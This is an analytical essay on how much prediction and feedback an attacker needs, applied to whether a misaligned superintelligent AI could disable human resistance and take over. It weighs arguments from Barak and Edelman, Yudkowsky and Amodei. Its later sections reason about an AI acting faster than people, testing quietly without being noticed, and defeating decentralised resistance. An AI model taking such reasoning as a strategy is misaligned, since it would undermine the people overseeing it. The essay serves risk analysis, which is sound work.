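Some systems move too fast for a controller to measure, calculate and act within one cycle. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a method for these systems that calculates each correction one or more cycles ahead. This requires prediction, but only over the length of the delay. An attacker with good feedback therefore has to forecast about as far ahead as it takes him to learn of a result and respond to it, which might be two days in a two-year war.

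### Where feedback fails

An attacker can photograph a bridge, but he has to infer a minister's doubts from speeches, intercepted calls and rumours, and the minister may be lying. Errors in reports have much the same effect as delay. Suppose the helmsman gets a reading of his position every minute, each with a random error of typically 8.5 metres. If he combines the readings as well as possible, his typical distance from the line settles at 3 metres, the same as with perfect readings that arrive eight minutes late. With reading errors of 3.5 metres, it settles at 2 metres. A superhuman modeller would get more out of poor reports than a human staff does, but it would need better reports to stay closer to the line than this.

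Political results are also slow to appear. If a government takes a month to show whether it is weakening, an attacker who acts every day will take about thirty more actions before he sees the effect of the first. By then he can't easily tell which action worked.

Some acts cannot be undone. When the death of Ali Khamenei failed to produce a government they preferred, the United States and Israel could change their later strikes but not that one. Some invented figures show how much foresight is worth in such cases. Suppose that each attempt at something has a 30 per cent chance of success. If failures cost nothing, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97 per cent of the time. If each attempt also has a 10 per cent chance of ending the whole enterprise, and the attacker can otherwise keep trying, his chance of eventual success is

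0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

If every failure is final, his chance is 30 per cent, and he can raise it only by knowing more before he starts.

Defenders can use feedback too. According to one comment in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, defenders who see and react faster than the attacker can cancel his influence with much less intelligence, unless his attack disables them. According to another, if an AI had to keep influencing someone to keep him on a course, a few days in the countryside might be enough for him to think clearly again.

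### Three aims

An attacker who wants less can usually manage with less prediction. The table compares three aims.

| Aim | What the attacker has to forecast | How he finds out whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a machine | How the machine responds to damage | It stops, often at once |
| End organised resistance | Whether people can still act together, and how soon they will recover | Resistance fades over weeks or months, though people may only be waiting |
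| Secure obedience | What many people will do, day after day, including when they think nobody is watching | Largely from reports by the people he wants to control |

A machine can fail in far more ways than it can work, so an attacker who wants to stop it doesn't need to predict which fault he will cause. To end organised resistance he has to deal with people, but he can ignore much of what they think if they have lost the means to act together. He still has to predict whether they will find a way around the damage, as Iran's local commanders did.

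An attacker who wants obedience needs particular people to take particular actions for years. People who obey out of fear may stop when the threat recedes, and those who only pretend to obey will try to hide it. The attacker therefore has to make the hardest forecasts with the least reliable feedback.

EBO's planners often wanted something close to obedience. A government that accepts terms has to keep to them after the bombing stops, and the memorandum that Iran signed in June 2026 held for only three weeks. EBO's failures are therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who wants less than obedience. Warden made part of this point in 1995, when he argued that an attacker who makes resistance physically impossible does not have to predict morale.

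The ranking is only approximate, because an easy aim can turn into a harder one. An attacker who wants a machine to stay stopped for years also has to deal with the people who would repair it. A hard aim can also turn out to be easier, since some rulers get obedience with crude methods. Germany's police state kept exhausted and disillusioned people at work in 1944 without forecasting what each of them would do. But it already had officials, informers and records, which a foreign attacker would have had to build or take over.

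### Would chaos protect people from a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. If it were far more intelligent than they were, it might try to disable their resistance so that they could not stop or change it. It would need their obedience as well only if it needed their work.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that an AI's intelligence would help it less than people assume. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that has long-term goals and far outperforms today's humans in many fields. But by then people would also have AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, and could check that work on its merits. Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI with long-term plans would have an overwhelming advantage over people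 with such tools.

Their main reason is that unpredictability limits planning. Far enough ahead, the best possible forecast of a complicated system is no better than a simple rule of thumb, which people can use too. They don't claim that societies are chaotic in the strict sense. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions of moderate difficulty, because effort makes little difference on questions that are nearly certain or nearly hopeless.

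Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An adviser can justify a suggestion by its measurable effect, as when selling a product at a loss gains market share. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because they think real events are too unpredictable.

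Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, heads of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2. Yet the heads of firms earned about three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

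In the same figures, the heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 5.8, and those of firms with 25 to 249 employees averaged 6.2. So chief executives' scores rise with firm size, which suggests that intelligence has some value in running larger firms. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, agrees that a long horizon reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doesn't think it makes the best possible performance easy to reach, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are themselves hard to find. He explains the Swedish scores differently, suggesting that companies may have to accept somewhat less intelligence to get other qualities, such as charisma. He thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that an AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

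Feedback weakens Barak and Edelman's argument further. An AI that is better than people only over short horizons may not need a ten-year plan if it can make a slightly better decision every day for ten years. Barak and Edelman could reply that people would correct their course just as often, using their own AI tools. But those tools would have to be trustworthy and about as good as the hostile AI, and people would have to act on the tools' advice in time. Barak and Edelman expect AIs trained only on short tasks to be trustworthy, though they concede that such training might produce long-term goals by accident.

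One reader of their blog objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, so they would have to show that every such strategy fails. Another pointed out that scientists follow long plans too. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that great intelligence would help much with manipulation. Their example is that human intelligence is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* replied that he was clearly better at this than another dog would be, because he could, for example, distract the dog. The 2026 persuasion study, in which AI systems did better than champion debaters, also counts against Barak and Edelman's doubts,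 at least where people are willing to listen.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to show that people can predict a result without predicting the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he wrote that he could not predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster, but could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can't predict the turns in an unfamiliar city, but he knows where the car will end up. He only has to know what his friend wants and believe that he can plan the route and knows the city well enough.

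An AI might beat people without knowing in advance how it would do so, so people can't conclude that they are safe just because they can't think of a way it could win. A player who has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round of a contest, independently of the other rounds, will be ahead after 100 rounds about 82 per cent of the time, and after 1,000 rounds about 99.9 per cent of the time, even though nobody, including him, can predict which rounds he will win. If a single round decides the contest, however, his chance is only 55 per cent.

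Critics can answer that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. People expected Kasparov to win because he had beaten strong players for years under the same rules. No AI has a comparable record against a whole society. Yudkowsky himself notes that the friend's knowledge of the city depends on the city as well as the friend. A driver who knows the streets today may get lost if other people keep changing them.

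How much prediction an attacker needs also depends on its starting position. A chess grandmaster who begins without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and people would begin with nearly all the territory, factories and armies. Even without such a handicap, the superhuman Go program KataGo lost most of its games to a person who had learned a weakness in its play.

A result can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine, where the ball is sure to reach the bottom although it isn't trying to. A war may be predictable in the same way if one side has so much more fuel and industry that it would win even with mediocre generals.

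### What intelligence can't hurry

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list what would hold back a very intelligent AI. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asked how much each task would gain from still more intelligence, as an economist might ask how much an air force gains from more pilots when it has run out of planes.

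He named five limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on living cells takes days however clever the experimenter is. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and concern about harming people rule out many shortcuts. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei agrees that far more computing power would extend a forecast of a chaotic system only slightly. He suspects that an economy behaves somewhat like one, which would make it hard to run from the centre. But he reports an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggested that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

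Some of these limits would constrain a hostile AI less than others. Amodei was writing about the good that AI could do, but an AI that did not care about laws or people's safety could ignore many of the human constraints. It would still have to wait for events to unfold, work with the data it had and obey physics.

Readers on LessWrong thought Amodei had underestimated AI, because they saw no reason for progress to stop a little above the level of the best humans. One doubted that anyone could rule out speeding up or avoiding most of the bottlenecks. Amodei himself expects intelligence to find ways around many of them eventually. For an attacker, that might mean better sources of information, which would shorten the delay in his feedback but do much less to extend the prediction horizon of a chaotic system.

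The blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) makes the opposite criticism, that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects. This is a reason to expect useful inventions to spread slowly, but it is less reassuring about an attack, because the same institutions might be slow to agree on a defence.

In his later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei discussed the same level of AI. Fortune (2026) quotes his judgement that if such a "country" chose to, it "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He also suggested that it could act through machines even if people refused to cooperate. The two essays are compatible, since an AI slowed by the 2024 limits could still be faster than people, and it might win without the long-range forecasts that chaos rules out. But we cannot infer from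 those limits how likely that is.

### How an AI differs from a state at war

*The Adolescence of Technology* supposes that an AI "country" could take ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. That speed would remove only part of the delay in its feedback. Suppose news takes three days to arrive and a human staff takes five more to decide what to do. At one step a day, the delay is eight steps and the typical error is 3. An AI that decided at once would cut the delay to three steps and the error to 2. It would also need immediate news to reduce the error to 1.

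The AI's speed would also put people at a disadvantage. If it could act ten times while they decided on one response, they would always be responding to a situation ten steps old. This matters most where actions take effect quickly, as in a computer network, and less where both sides have to wait for something like a harvest or an election. Fast targeting in 2026 did not make Iran's leaders accept terms quickly.

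Millions of copies of an AI system could watch many places at once and combine what they learned, whereas human staffs often fail to share what they know. But the copies may also have the same weaknesses, so an opponent who found a way to mislead one could perhaps mislead the rest.

An attacker in an ordinary war can aim at a decision by one government. Humanity has no government that could surrender on its behalf, and no single command that an attack could disable. In an invented case with 200 independent centres of resistance, each with a 95 per cent chance of losing the ability to act, the chance that all of them lose it is

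0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

The true chance could be far higher, because countries share suppliers, software and habits, so one failure could affect many of them at once. A few survivors might also be too weak to change the result. The lack of common leadership also makes it harder for people to recognise a threat and respond together. Iran's local commands could fight on alone because somebody had prepared them to, but nobody has prepared the world as a whole in this way.

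An AI would also have to succeed without having practised the whole attempt, whereas states have fought earlier wars and their forces hold exercises. Barak and Edelman point out that programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, could try a move, see what followed and return to the same position, which nobody can do in the real world. They add that if each step of a plan might lead to a dead end, a learner's chance of getting any useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. If the risk were 10 per cent at each step, a random attempt would get through 20 steps about 12 per cent of the time and 50 steps about 0.5 per cent of the time.

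The AI could practise in a simulation, but the results would not reveal where the simulation described society wrongly. It could also learn from small real-world tests if people didn't notice or didn't react, but the full attempt would provoke reactions that those tests had not. If a failure led people to shut the AI down, it could try only once.

People could not rehearse their whole response either, though they could test parts of it and fix what failed. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI tools could help people write much more software with mathematical proofs that it is secure. An attacker's better forecasting does not weaken a sound proof, but the proof covers only the properties that somebody specified.
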